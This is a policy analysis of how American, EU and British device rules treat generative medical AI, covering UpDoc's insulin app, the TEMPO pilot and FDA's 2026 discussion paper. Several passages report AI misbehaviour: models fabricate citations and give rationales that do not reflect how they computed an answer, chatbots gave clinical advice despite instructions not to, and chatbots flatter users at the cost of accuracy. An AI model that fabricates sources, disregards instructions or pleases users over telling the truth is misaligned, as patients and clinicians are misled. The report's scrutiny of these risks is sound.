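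A language model can write a plausible basis for any recommendation, including a wrong one. It might cite a paper that does not exist, which a doctor will discover when trying to open it. It might cite the real labelling for apixaban but misstate the weight limit in the dosing rule as 50 kg, which the doctor will notice only by reading the labelling. Or it might state the rule correctly but apply it to the wrong patient weight. Even an explanation without factual errors may not describe how the model arrived at the dose. The model generates both the dose and the reasons one token at a time, and nothing in that process ensures that the reasons match how it computed the dose.

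A maker could still argue that such a product qualifies. The statutory test is what the maker intends, and a company that adds citations for doctors to check intends to enable review. On this view, a fabricated citation is a malfunction, like a diagnosis that a scribe adds by accident, and does not change the product's legal status.

FDA's interpretation makes that argument hard to defend. The agency expects the sources behind a recommendation to be identified and available to the user, and a paper that doesn't exist can't meet that expectation. Under Criterion 2, it expects reference information to be independently verified as accurate and reliable. It also says it will keep regulating software that bases a specific diagnosis on information nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources, and a general model's training data is hard to trace this way. A doctor who checks a generated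 dose against the same software's explanation is still relying on that software.

So text that the model writes probably cannot meet Criterion 4 by itself, but a source that conventional software retrieves and displays can. The dosing tool could copy Mrs Ellis's age, weight and creatinine from her record, with the date of each, and show them beside the dosing paragraph from the current labelling. For drug interaction alerts, FDA recommends a direct link to a trusted source such as DailyMed, the US government's collection of drug labelling, and that would work here too. The doctor could then check the dose in under a minute without relying on the generated text. FDA does not identify any of its examples as a language model, so it has yet to confirm this reading.

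A tool that uses retrieval can still give the doctor the wrong fact to review, for example by displaying the older of two weights in the record. Criterion 4 also works best for simple questions, where the doctor needs the software least, because harder questions take longer to check. For a patient with cancer, kidney failure and a transplant, a recommendation might be based on ten papers, and few doctors would read them between appointments.

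### EU Rule 11, phrase by phrase

The EU has no equivalent exclusion for advice that a clinician can check. Its rule for classifying software, Rule 11 of the EU MDR, applies whether or not the software shows its sources, and its wording is broad:

- **"intended to provide information"**: the maker's stated purpose counts, and the information can take any form, including a paragraph of generated text.
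- **"which is used to take decisions"**: the rule sets no minimum influence. Information that a doctor weighs against ten other facts still counts.
- **"with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes"**: choosing a dose is a therapeutic decision. Allocating hospital beds is not.
- **"have an impact that may cause"**: software that meets the description so far is in Class IIa, unless the decisions may cause serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention (Class IIb), or death or irreversible deterioration (Class III). The word "may" makes severity decisive and leaves out probability.

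The rule also puts software that monitors physiological processes in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is in Class I. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, finds that very little software falls into Class I. Its examples include a cardio training app that recommends workouts.

Read literally, Rule 11 would put the dosing tool in Class III, because a wrong dose of a blood thinner can kill. The Medical Device Coordination Group softens this in its guidance with a table that it adapted from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which regulators around the world align their rules. The table combines what the software's information does with how serious the patient's situation is:

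| What the information does | Critical situation | Serious situation | Non-serious situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | III | IIb | IIa |
| Drives clinical management | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Informs clinical management | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The forum's definition of driving clinical management includes helping clinicians use medicines safely, which describes the dosing tool well. Atrial fibrillation in an outpatient clinic is probably serious rather than critical, so the tool would be in Class IIa. In intensive care, it would be in Class IIb. Most language-model tools that answer doctors' questions about particular patients will fall into one of those two classes, and their makers will need a notified body.

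### The Commission's proposal to change Rule 11

Many in the industry consider this excessive. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that a recent EU evaluation found "unnecessary up-classification", especially of software that contributes only indirectly to clinical decisions. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) included a new Rule 11 in a wider revision of the device regulations.

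The new rule starts software in Class I and raises its class according to the clinical situation and the role its output plays. Nada Alkhayat, a policy officer at the Commission, said the rule aims to align the classes with the forum's table and to keep software that has little effect on patients out of the high classes (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*). The lowest of the forum's four risk categories contains three of the table's nine combinations: output that informs clinical management in a serious situation, and output that informs or drives it in a non-serious one. Current EU guidance puts all three in Class IIa. Following the table faithfully would presumably move them to Class I and leave the dosing tool in its current class.

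Readers of the draft disagree about how it would classify most medical software. The consultancy deGRANDSON, in *Most SaMD to be reclassified as MDR Class 1*, expects the vast majority to end up in Class I, where manufacturers certify their own products. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* concludes that almost all of it will stay in Class IIa or above. Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* explains the disagreement. The draft's opening words make Class I the general rule, but the exceptions are so broad that use in "non-serious situations" might be enough for Class IIa. If so, the general rule would hardly ever apply, and Solicitors Journal has the better reading. Alkhayat conceded that the forum's table had been hard to put into legal wording, and invited suggestions.

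COCIR, a trade association for makers of imaging equipment and health software, argues in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that the terms "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation. It would make clinician oversight part of the test for classifying software. That would bring EU law closer to the American approach, but it would also lower a product's class on the strength of clinicians' checks, whose reliability nobody has measured for generated text.

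The proposal is not yet law. In a progress report, the Council of the EU (2026) noted that national governments welcomed the proposal's objectives but needed more work to agree on a common position. The European Parliament's health committee has adopted a text that largely keeps the Commission's version, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, and the present Rule 11 applies until they do.

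The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, has criticised the committee's text, saying that exemptions from the EU's AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members are notified bodies, which earn fees from those checks. Even so, a generative product in Class I would reach patients without anyone outside the company checking its error rate.

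### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. MDCG 2025-6, published jointly by the Medical Device Coordination Group and the EU's AI Board in June 2025, explains how the Act applies to medical devices. A device is high-risk if it is an AI system or uses one as a safety component, and if device law requires a notified body to assess it. A dosing tool therefore counts as high-risk in Class IIa but not in Class I. The new Rule 11 could thus remove both the notified body's assessment and the AI Act's high-risk duties from any software it moves down to Class I. High-risk status under the AI Act does not raise a product's class under the EU MDR.

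Many of the duties overlap with what device makers already do, such as managing risks and keeping technical documentation, and a maker can use one set of documents for both laws. But the maker must also govern the quality of its training data, build in automatic logs, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions. It must also design the product so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and stay alert to automation bias. For the dosing tool, this last duty could lead to much the same display of sources as FDA's Criterion 4. A good display helps keep the product outside device law in America, but in the EU the product is still regulated as a device and the display is one of many requirements.

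The AI Act also requires companies that make general-purpose models to inform firms that build on a model about its capabilities and limits. This helps a device maker that does not own its foundation model, although the Act does not require as much detail as a notified body might want.

The Commission wanted to exempt devices from most of the AI Act's high-risk duties, while Parliament wanted to write AI requirements into the device regulations themselves. The Council insisted on keeping both laws in force, and MedTech Europe, the device industry's association, reports that the Council's position prevailed. According to Gleiss Lutz, the compromise of 7 May 2026 allows the Commission to limit the AI Act's application where device law already gives equivalent protection. The compromise became part of the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the high-risk duties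 for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. MedTech Europe now regards the revision of the device regulations as the place to reopen the argument, so the exemptions that worry the TÜV-Verband could still become law.

### Great Britain's older rules

British law has no equivalent of the EU's Rule 11 on software, and advisory software reaches a higher class mainly by helping to diagnose. According to the MHRA's guidance on scribes, software that supplies decisive information for a diagnosis is in Class IIa. A tool that recommends a dose for a disease the doctor has already diagnosed supplies no such information, so it probably falls into Class I by default. The result is odd, because software that suggests a harmless skin condition would need assessment by an approved body, while software that recommends the dose of a blood thinner would not.

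In 2022, after a public consultation, the British government announced that it intended to base its classes for software on the IMDRF's categories, which would move the dosing tool into a higher class. The EU is aiming for the same categories, but the Commission thinks its current classes are too high, while the British government thinks its own are too low. The MHRA was still applying the older rules in its July 2026 guidance.

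The National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare may influence what replaces the current rules. The MHRA launched it in September 2025, with Alastair Denniston as chair, to advise on a new framework for AI. That December, the commission called for evidence on how to modernise the rules, how to keep patients safe as products change after approval, and how to divide responsibility among regulators, companies, health-care organisations and individuals. Any new class rule would still need legislation.

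The likely treatment of the dosing tool, if its maker designs it carefully and sells it for outpatient clinics, looks like this:

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Fails Criterion 3 because it gives one answer, but FDA does not enforce the requirements | Device, Class IIa | Device, Class I |
| Outside check before sale | None | Notified body | None |
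| Extra duties for AI | None under device law | AI Act, from August 2028 | None under device law |
| What could change the result | Urgent use, images or signals as input, or a basis the doctor cannot review | Use in intensive care, or a new Rule 11 | New classes based on the IMDRF's categories |

In Northern Ireland the EU column applies. A small change in the facts would reverse the American result. FDA's list of devices includes software that uses a patient's symptoms and blood level of digoxin, a heart drug, to estimate the likelihood of poisoning and recommend the antidote. That software also answers a question about a drug and a particular patient, but the decision is urgent.

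### Chatbots whose makers disclaim medical use

The doctor could also put the question about Mrs Ellis to an ordinary chatbot. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether two popular language models could be made to give advice that would make software a device under FDA's criteria. The models readily gave such advice across a range of clinical scenarios. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* adds that the researchers used the models as a clinician might, and that the models gave this advice even when told not to, and most often in simulated emergencies.

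The models are now several generations old, and newer ones may follow instructions better. But the finding about emergencies is a problem for any maker that hopes to meet the four criteria by instructing its model to stay within them, because FDA is least willing to leave urgent advice unregulated. Refusing to answer is not obviously safer, since specific and immediate advice may be the most useful thing a chatbot can give a bystander when someone has collapsed.

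In all three systems, whether a chatbot is a medical device depends first on what its maker intends, so device-like output alone does not make it one. Weissman and colleagues themselves call for regulation only if language models are formally deployed for clinical use. A company that sells a general assistant, makes no medical claims and tells users not to rely on it for medical advice has a good case that its product is not a medical device. Frequent medical use does not change that, just as it does not make a search engine a device.

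A company has a weaker case for going without authorisation once it builds a product specifically for health. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space within its chatbot where users can connect their medical records and wellness apps. OpenAI states that it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that its intended use does include diagnosing from symptoms and referring people for care, without real safeguards, and that FDA should be obliged to step in. FDA can infer intent from a product's design, and a company that connects a chatbot to someone's test results presumably expects the person to ask what the results mean. Because the users are patients, the exclusion for clinicians' software would not help OpenAI.

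FDA's policy on wellness products might let some chatbots avoid authorisation, but a chatbot would have difficulty meeting its conditions. The agency revised the policy on the same day as the decision-support guidance, and now accepts that a wearable may estimate blood pressure or glucose without being a device if its maker intends the figures only for wellness. The product may suggest that a user see a professional, but it may not describe a reading as abnormal or guide specific clinical action. A wristband can follow that rule because its designers write every message in advance. A user will eventually ask a chatbot with access to the same readings whether 165 over 100 is too high, and a truthful answer would describe the reading as abnormal.

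ECRI, a non-profit that studies patient safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among its health technology hazards for 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*. ECRI pointed out that widely available models are neither designed nor regulated for health care and tend to sacrifice accuracy to please users. The gravest cases have involved mental health. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025) cites documented harms, including suicides, and argues that device law should cover chatbots that behave like therapists.

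They argue that function should count for more than the maker's stated purpose, as the Royal College of Physicians did for scribes, and the statutes pose the same obstacle. For chatbots, however, regulators have more evidence of the maker's intent. A company can see from its usage data that people seek treatment from its product, and it can change how the product responds. If the company keeps a therapist persona or a health tab because users like it, a disclaimer in the terms of service is weak evidence of its intent. Regulators could act on features like these without claiming authority over every general-purpose model.

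The current rules are hardest on companies that openly state a medical purpose. *Walking backward to ensure risk management of large language models in medicine* examines how a firm that adapts a general model to a medical task can support claims about its safety under the EU MDR. Risk management normally starts from the intended purpose and shapes the design around it, but here another company has already designed the model for no particular purpose. The firm behind the dosing tool would have to solve that problem, pay a notified body and prepare for the AI Act. A doctor in Paris who finds the certified tool too expensive can instead type Mrs Ellis's details into a free chatbot whose answers no regulator has required anyone to test.

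## Which generative devices have been authorised

In June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced that FDA had cleared the first medical device software to use "patient-facing large language models". That month, the Congressional Research Service reported that FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative device, and in September a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it still had not. These statements may not conflict, because UpDoc counts any device that contains a language model, while FDA has used a narrower definition that requires the model to be integral to what the device does.

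UpDoc, a Californian start-up, has clearance for an app that helps people with diabetes adjust their insulin. The announcement gave no clearance number. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory services to device makers, left open whether the company meant a clearance from 23 December 2025 or a newer one. Two law firms, McGuireWoods in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* and Steptoe in *The Weekly Inference*, link the announcement to the December clearance.

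### How UpDoc sets a dose

People with type 2 diabetes who start insulin usually need several dose changes before their blood sugar settles, and each change can mean another appointment. UpDoc makes these changes between appointments, following a plan that a clinician sets up in a web portal. The clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar range and the rule for adjusting the dose.

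The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and the doses they have taken. They can type these into the app, connect a glucose meter, or talk or chat with the "UpDoc Agent". The software calculates the next dose from the clinician's settings. According to Steptoe, the language model handles the conversation and a deterministic algorithm calculates the dose, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

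Suppose a patient takes 20 units of long-acting insulin a day, and the target for morning glucose readings is 80 to 130 mg/dL. The clinician adds two units if the last three readings average more than 130, and subtracts four if any is below 70. This rule is invented, but clinicians use similar ones. Readings of 148, 152 and 141 average 147, so the new dose is 22 units.

UpDoc also limits how fast a dose can change. According to the company's summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, each adjustment is at most 20% unless the clinician specifies otherwise. The software can raise the dose at most once every three to ten days, depending on the insulin. It can lower the dose daily, but repeated reductions trigger a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan covers, the software may change the dose or lock. For any other symptom, it locks and tells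 the patient to seek medical attention.

### What FDA reviewed

FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) route, 85 days after receiving the application. The predicate was d-Nav, an older insulin dose calculator into which patients type their readings. FDA puts both products in the category "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", which also covers drug dose calculators. UpDoc listed its voice and chat interfaces as a difference from d-Nav and concluded that they raised no new issues of safety or effectiveness.

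FDA had written in 2024 that a generative device would probably fail this comparison with a non-generative predicate. Innolitics thinks UpDoc succeeded because its use is narrow and the clinical decision stays within limits the clinician has set. A company whose language model chose the dose would have found it much harder to argue that its product was equivalent to a calculator.

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists both non-clinical performance and clinical studies as "Not applicable", but FDA did review usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks, along with the company's software tests, risk analysis and cybersecurity measures. The agency expected the level of documentation it reserves for software of "major" concern, because a wrong insulin dose can do serious harm.

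But FDA did not publish the results needed to calculate an error rate. The summary does not say how many people took part in the usability studies or how often the agent misrecorded a spoken reading. It also does not mention a language model. Innolitics cites a January 2024 press report that UpDoc's technology used GPT-4 and several Google models, but the public record does not show which of these, if any, the cleared version uses.

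UpDoc says its platform follows a "landmark" trial led by its founders at Stanford. Innolitics identifies this as a randomised trial of voice-based AI for adjusting long-acting insulin, which ran from March 2021 to December 2022. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the trial cannot have measured how often that model misinterprets or wrongly records what a patient says. UpDoc did no clinical testing for the clearance.

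FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a list of future changes that UpDoc may make without a new submission. The company may add insulins, raise the maximum dose that a clinician can set, support dosing by meal, add ways of entering data and offer the app in languages such as Spanish and Mandarin. The dosing logic must still be deterministic after every change, and data imported from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. None of the categories covers a change of language model.

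Some of these changes could affect the conversation more than the dosing. In Mandarin, for example, 14 is *shísì* and 40 is *sìshí*, the same two syllables in the opposite order. If UpDoc extended spoken entry to Mandarin, the speech recogniser could make errors that English speakers never encountered, even if the dosing rule passed every test.

### What fixed rules prevent

When fixed rules set the dose, a language model cannot invent one as an AI scribe can invent an examination. The dose depends only on the clinician's plan and the recorded data. Engineers can test the rules at every boundary, for instance with averages of 130 and 131, and be confident that they will work the same way in a patient's home. They could not do this if the model wrote the dose itself.

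The data can still be wrong. Innolitics says the main risk arises when the model extracts facts from the conversation and passes them on. In the next table, the patient from the earlier example takes 20 units and has already reported readings of 124 and 128.

| What the patient says next | What the software records | Result under the clinician's rule |
|---|---|---|
| "One fifteen" | 115 | The average is 122 and the dose stays at 20 |
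| "One fifteen" | 150 | The average is 134 and the dose rises to 22 |
| "Sixty-two" | 162 | The average is 138 and the dose rises to 22, when it should fall to 16 |
| "A bit shaky before breakfast, fine now" | No symptoms | The software does not lock or adjust the dose for the symptom |

The first mistake is fairly harmless, because two extra units are unlikely to hurt this patient and later readings will probably correct the dose. The mistake in the third row is dangerous, because the patient has low blood sugar, which too much insulin can cause, and the software recommends more insulin. It would normally tell someone with a low reading to eat something sweet, but it has no low reading on record.

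The 20% limit helps, but it applies to each adjustment. If a clinician's rule allowed increases of 20% and the model kept misrecording the same patient's readings, three wrong increases would take the dose from 20 units to almost 35. The maximum dose would prevent this only if the clinician had set it below that level. Repeated errors are plausible if the speech recogniser has trouble with the patient's accent.

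The model may also leave out symptoms. When a patient mentions something the plan does not cover, the lock protects them only if the model records it. For example, a model may omit shakiness, a common sign of low blood sugar, because the patient adds "fine now".

The agent can also give patients their new instructions. FDA's documents do not explain whether it reads out fixed text or writes the instructions itself. If the model writes them, it could change 22 units to 32 even though the rule had produced the correct dose. A patient might also ask whether to skip insulin on a day of fasting, and an unconstrained model would probably answer even if the clinician's plan did not cover the question.

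A connected glucose meter avoids misheard readings, and the app records readings and current instructions for the patient to check. Reading each number back to the patient would also help. These checks work best for patients who know what the number should be, and less well for those who are new to insulin or confused by low blood sugar.

The same limits would apply to the apixaban tool described earlier. If its maker coded the labelling's rule instead of having a model generate the recommendation, the tool would never misstate the weight limit, but it would still recommend the wrong dose if a language model had misread Mrs Ellis's weight. A doctor might notice that error, whereas UpDoc's patients receive each new dose at home without a clinician approving it first. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), FDA's August 2026 discussion paper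 puts advice on adjusting long-acting insulin high on its risk scale even when the software only gives information.

Developers can code fixed rules only where doctors have agreed on a protocol, as they have for adjusting insulin and blood pressure drugs. No comparable formula exists for working out why someone is tired or what to tell a person with depression.

### Whether UpDoc counts as generative

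In its 2024 briefing, FDA used "GenAI-enabled device" for a device in which generative models are "integral to the device's output or functionality", meaning that they are critical to its main functions or directly enable its output.

UpDoc can reasonably fall outside that definition. Its main function is to calculate an insulin dose, and a patient could get the same result by typing in the readings instead of speaking to the agent. But when a patient does use the agent, the recorded conversation determines the dose, so the model arguably directly enables the output. FDA has not publicly explained why UpDoc is missing from its count, and it may have treated the conversation as another method of data entry.

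The narrower definition makes sense for deciding how much clinical evidence to require, since a model that chooses treatment needs more evidence than one that records numbers. It is less useful for deciding whether fabrication can harm a patient, because a language model's mistake in UpDoc, an authorised device, can change an insulin dose however FDA classifies the device.

The clearance also covers less than UpDoc's marketing describes. FDA cleared insulin instructions for adults with type 2 diabetes. In its June announcement, the company described AI agents that complete tasks "autonomously" for clinicians, adjust medications, facilitate laboratory orders and coordinate with care teams. Some of the other tasks may be administrative and not need clearance, but FDA told the company in the clearance letter that a major change in intended use would require a new submission.

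UpDoc (2026) announced in September that the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a US government research funder, had selected it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system, with Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA taking part. UpDoc would still need authorisation to sell the system. The design that got UpDoc through the 510(k) route, in which every dose follows a clinician's plan, may be hard to keep in a more autonomous product.

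### Breakthrough designation

Several products with a larger generative component have a breakthrough designation from FDA. FDA grants this to devices that may offer more effective treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. The maker gets more contact with FDA's reviewers and priority review of its application, but the device still needs authorisation before it can be sold.

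The Congressional Research Service reports that the FDA gave the designation to a patient-facing clinical application from RecovryAI in March 2026. MedTech Dive lists three others. Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners are each developing a feature that interprets chest X-rays and drafts the report. Modella AI's tool analyses pathology images together with clinical data.

In the X-ray products, the generated text is the clinical output, and no fixed rule can convert an image into a paragraph of findings. A model might write that there is no fluid around the lungs because that sentence appears in most reports, much as scribes record normal examinations that never happened. Radiologists can catch this more easily than a scribe's users can, because they still have the image and can look at it before reading the draft. If they read the draft first, they may see in the image what the draft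 led them to expect.

A company can truthfully advertise a breakthrough designation while its product is still unproven. FDA grants the designation based on what a device could do for patients, often before the maker has finished the studies that would show whether it does.

### The TEMPO pilot

Some patients can already use generative devices that FDA knows about but has not authorised. FDA's *TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* describes a scheme, open to applicants since January 2026, in which the agency exercises enforcement discretion for selected makers. FDA may choose not to enforce requirements such as premarket authorisation and the rules for investigational devices, and a maker can also ask it not to enforce its regulations on informed consent and ethics review.

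The waiver applies only to care under ACCESS, a new Medicare payment model that pays providers for improving the health of people with chronic conditions. Medicare is the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. To qualify, a device must be for outpatients under a clinician's supervision and must not present a potential for serious risk. Its maker must collect and report data from real use, and FDA expects the maker to apply for authorisation eventually. The agency plans to select up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas.

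FDA looked at these products before admitting them. It asks for evidence that a device is adequately safe and could reasonably be expected to help patients, along with a plan for managing risk. But FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for their intended uses. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* says providers must obtain enhanced consent from patients before using one.

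By late August 2026 there were four participants. FDA's July page listed only the first, Dexcom, and mentioned "AI insights" without specifying the kind of AI. The evidence for the other three, and for the generative part of each product, comes from companies, consultants and the trade press.

| Maker | What the product does | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose sensor programme that gives tailored guidance and helps screen for diabetes | Reported for its insights |
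| Cadence | Proposes blood pressure drugs and doses to clinicians | Sources disagree |
| Limbic | Delivers talking therapy by telephone | Reported for its voice agent |
| SonderMind | App for anxiety and depression, used alongside therapy or medication | None reported |

Dexcom shows how a claim changes a product's status. In 2024 it added a generative feature that gives wellness recommendations to users of its over-the-counter glucose sensors, and said that this did not require a submission to FDA. In TEMPO, Dexcom intends its programme to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* describes that programme as having generative insights too, but the programme is a device because screening for a disease is a medical purpose.

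Cadence is harder to classify. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* reports that Cadence's technology uses generative AI. Cadence (2026) mentions only "AI-assisted functionality" that operates within predefined criteria and deterministic safety checks. Innolitics' *Cadence Enters TEMPO* (2026) concludes from the published intended use that the treatment logic is fixed. Cadence may well use a generative model elsewhere in its product, as UpDoc does, but nothing in the public description suggests that the model chooses the drug.

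Cadence's software, HypertensionOS, sends each proposal to a clinician, who decides whether to prescribe, a safeguard that UpDoc lacks. However, Innolitics notes that these clinicians work for Cadence, which makes the software, runs the care and receives the Medicare payments. Innolitics wants to see how often they reject the software's proposals, though a low rejection rate would be as ambiguous as light editing of a scribe's drafts.

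The figures Cadence cites are for its whole care programme, not the software alone. MedTech Dive describes a retrospective analysis of the software in more than 23,000 people, whose blood pressure fell by an average of 7/5 mm Hg after 30 weeks. But according to Innolitics, a study of 23,638 patients evaluated a service in which Cadence's staff monitored and treated people remotely, and HypertensionOS turns the protocol they followed by hand into software. The share of patients at their target rose from 21.5% to 36.6%, which the company's announcement calls a "70% relative increase". The study had no control group, and some patients would have improved anyway.

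### Therapy from a voice agent

Limbic's Unpacked is the clearest case of a generative device treating patients under the pilot. Its AI voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy in 20-minute telephone sessions to Medicare patients with significant anxiety or depression. Innolitics believes Unpacked is the first generative device to do substantial clinical work in the United States with FDA's explicit knowledge under such a waiver.

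A therapy session cannot follow a fixed rule the way an insulin adjustment can. Developers can prescribe the exercises and their order, but the agent has to respond to whatever the patient brings up. It might refer to a bereavement the patient never mentioned or give false reassurance about stopping an antidepressant, and checking its output against a formula would not catch either error.

Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that clinicians review each patient's progress and session content, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, said the agent lets the company support far more patients because it is less limited by the supply of clinicians. Reviewing sessions and supporting more patients conflict to some extent. At the speeds assumed earlier for consultations, the transcript of a 20-minute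 session would take about 11 minutes to read, so a clinician who read every transcript in full could oversee only about twice as many sessions as they could conduct. To oversee more, they would have to read summaries or selected passages, and the quality of their oversight would depend on how well the content was selected.

Limbic set up its own medical group to take part in ACCESS, so its reviewers, like Cadence's, work for the maker. Payment for results gives the company a reason to care whether patients improve. But Harper also said that ACCESS pays fairly little and that companies need technology to keep costs down, which gives them a reason to employ fewer reviewers.

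The company has published more than most. Harper said that its application was over 100 pages long and included nine peer-reviewed clinical studies, while Innolitics counts seven peer-reviewed papers. One recent study found that patients formed a stronger bond with a voice agent than with a text version of the same programme. A stronger bond may help therapy work, since patients who trust a therapist tend to continue, but it may also make them more likely to believe the agent when it is wrong.

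FDA requires that pilot devices not present a potential for serious risk. This condition is difficult to apply to therapy for depression, because a patient who is safe at enrolment can become suicidal later. MedTech Dive reports that Unpacked is unsuitable for people with several conditions, and that SonderMind's app excludes people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. These exclusions reduce the risk at enrolment, but safety after that depends on whether the alerts detect a change and a clinician responds in time.

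Some patients who do not get Unpacked will wait for a human therapist, and others will talk to a general chatbot with no clinician involved and no duty to report results to FDA. The pilot could well be an improvement for these patients. But it does not require a comparison group, so the data may show that patients improved without showing that the agent was the reason.

### Certificates in Europe and Britain

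At least one generative product has passed an outside assessment in the EU. Tandem's scribe obtained a Class IIa certificate in May 2026. Its main output is generated text, so it would be hard to argue that the model is incidental to the product. However, the scribe's stated purpose is documentation, and the clinician who held the consultation checks each note.

Prof. Valmed, from the German company Validated Medical Information, is more like the dosing tool for Mrs Ellis. It uses a language model to answer health professionals' clinical questions from selected medical sources, and has been certified in Class IIb. The dosing tool would probably be one class lower, in Class IIa, if used in an outpatient clinic.

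Outsiders cannot examine these products as closely as they can UpDoc. FDA publishes a summary of each 510(k) decision, although UpDoc's omits the error rates. The EU MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implantable and Class III devices, so a hospital that wants to know how often a Class IIa or IIb product fabricates content, or what rate the notified body considered acceptable, has to ask the manufacturer.

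Limbic also has a certificate in Britain, where Fierce Healthcare describes it as the first company to have a mental health AI product certified in Class IIa. The publication mentions Limbic Care, an AI companion that offers conversation and guided therapy exercises, but does not specify which product the certificate covers. Because British rules reserve Class IIa mainly for software that helps to diagnose, the certificate probably covers a tool for assessing new patients, not Limbic Care.

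Other generative products, such as the NHS tool Annie, are in Class I, which generally does not require review by an independent body. Counting every generative product with a CE mark or a British registration would therefore overstate how many have had that review.

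## Testing open-ended output before a device is sold

UpDoc uses fixed rules to set the dose, so its maker could test the dosing much as it would test a calculator. An AI voice therapist or a program that drafts X-ray reports has no such rules to test, and FDA has not told the makers of these products what evidence would be enough. The agency's most detailed ideas are in a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026. FDA says the paper is not draft or final guidance, does not change policy and does not indicate what evidence the agency will expect in future applications. Innolitics, a firm with a commercial interest in the subject, gives the fullest account of the paper and reports that it has 30 pages and 26 questions.

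### From the advisory committee to the discussion paper

FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, devoted its first meeting, on 20 and 21 November 2024, to generative devices. According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the committee thought evidence before sale should cover hallucination rates, error rates, the severity of errors and how much results vary across repeated tests. It also recommended stress tests and tests on unusual cases. Members recognised that a maker who builds on another company's foundation model might struggle to supply all this.

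Dr Badano of the FDA's device centre presented three ways to test generative products, according to another agency summary of the meeting. Standard datasets allow testing on a large scale, but a model may end up fitted to them. Experts can judge clinical relevance, but they are expensive and subjective. Automated graders need careful oversight, partly because information can leak between models. All three methods also appear in the 2026 paper.

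RAPS reported that some committee members doubted FDA should be involved at all, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine. Two months later, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) described a related dispute. AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, argued that FDA could already regulate these products adequately, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

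The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices. Many companies expected draft guidance to follow, but FDA released a discussion paper instead. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, it made policy case by case, accepting the first change control plans in 2020, well before Congress authorised them. The first generative AI devices to pass FDA review may therefore set the standard for later ones. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig", and that many companies are sticking to products outside device law until FDA clarifies what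 it wants.

### The risk grid

The paper proposes placing each function of a device on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts, from giving information, through directing the user towards an action and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The higher a function scores on both, the more evidence its maker would need. Three of FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them, show how the axes combine:

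- Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low on the grid. If the advice is wrong, the patient probably itches for longer.
- Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high, although it is also only information, because a patient wrongly told to stay at home could die.
- Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a clinician is as independent as a device can be. FDA still ranks it below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own.

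FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that advice can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less so. Reviewers would also consider how a conversation is likely to develop, since a chat might begin with general facts about blood thinners and end by telling the patient to skip a dose. Both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals would count as errors, so a chatbot could not pass by sending everyone to the emergency department.

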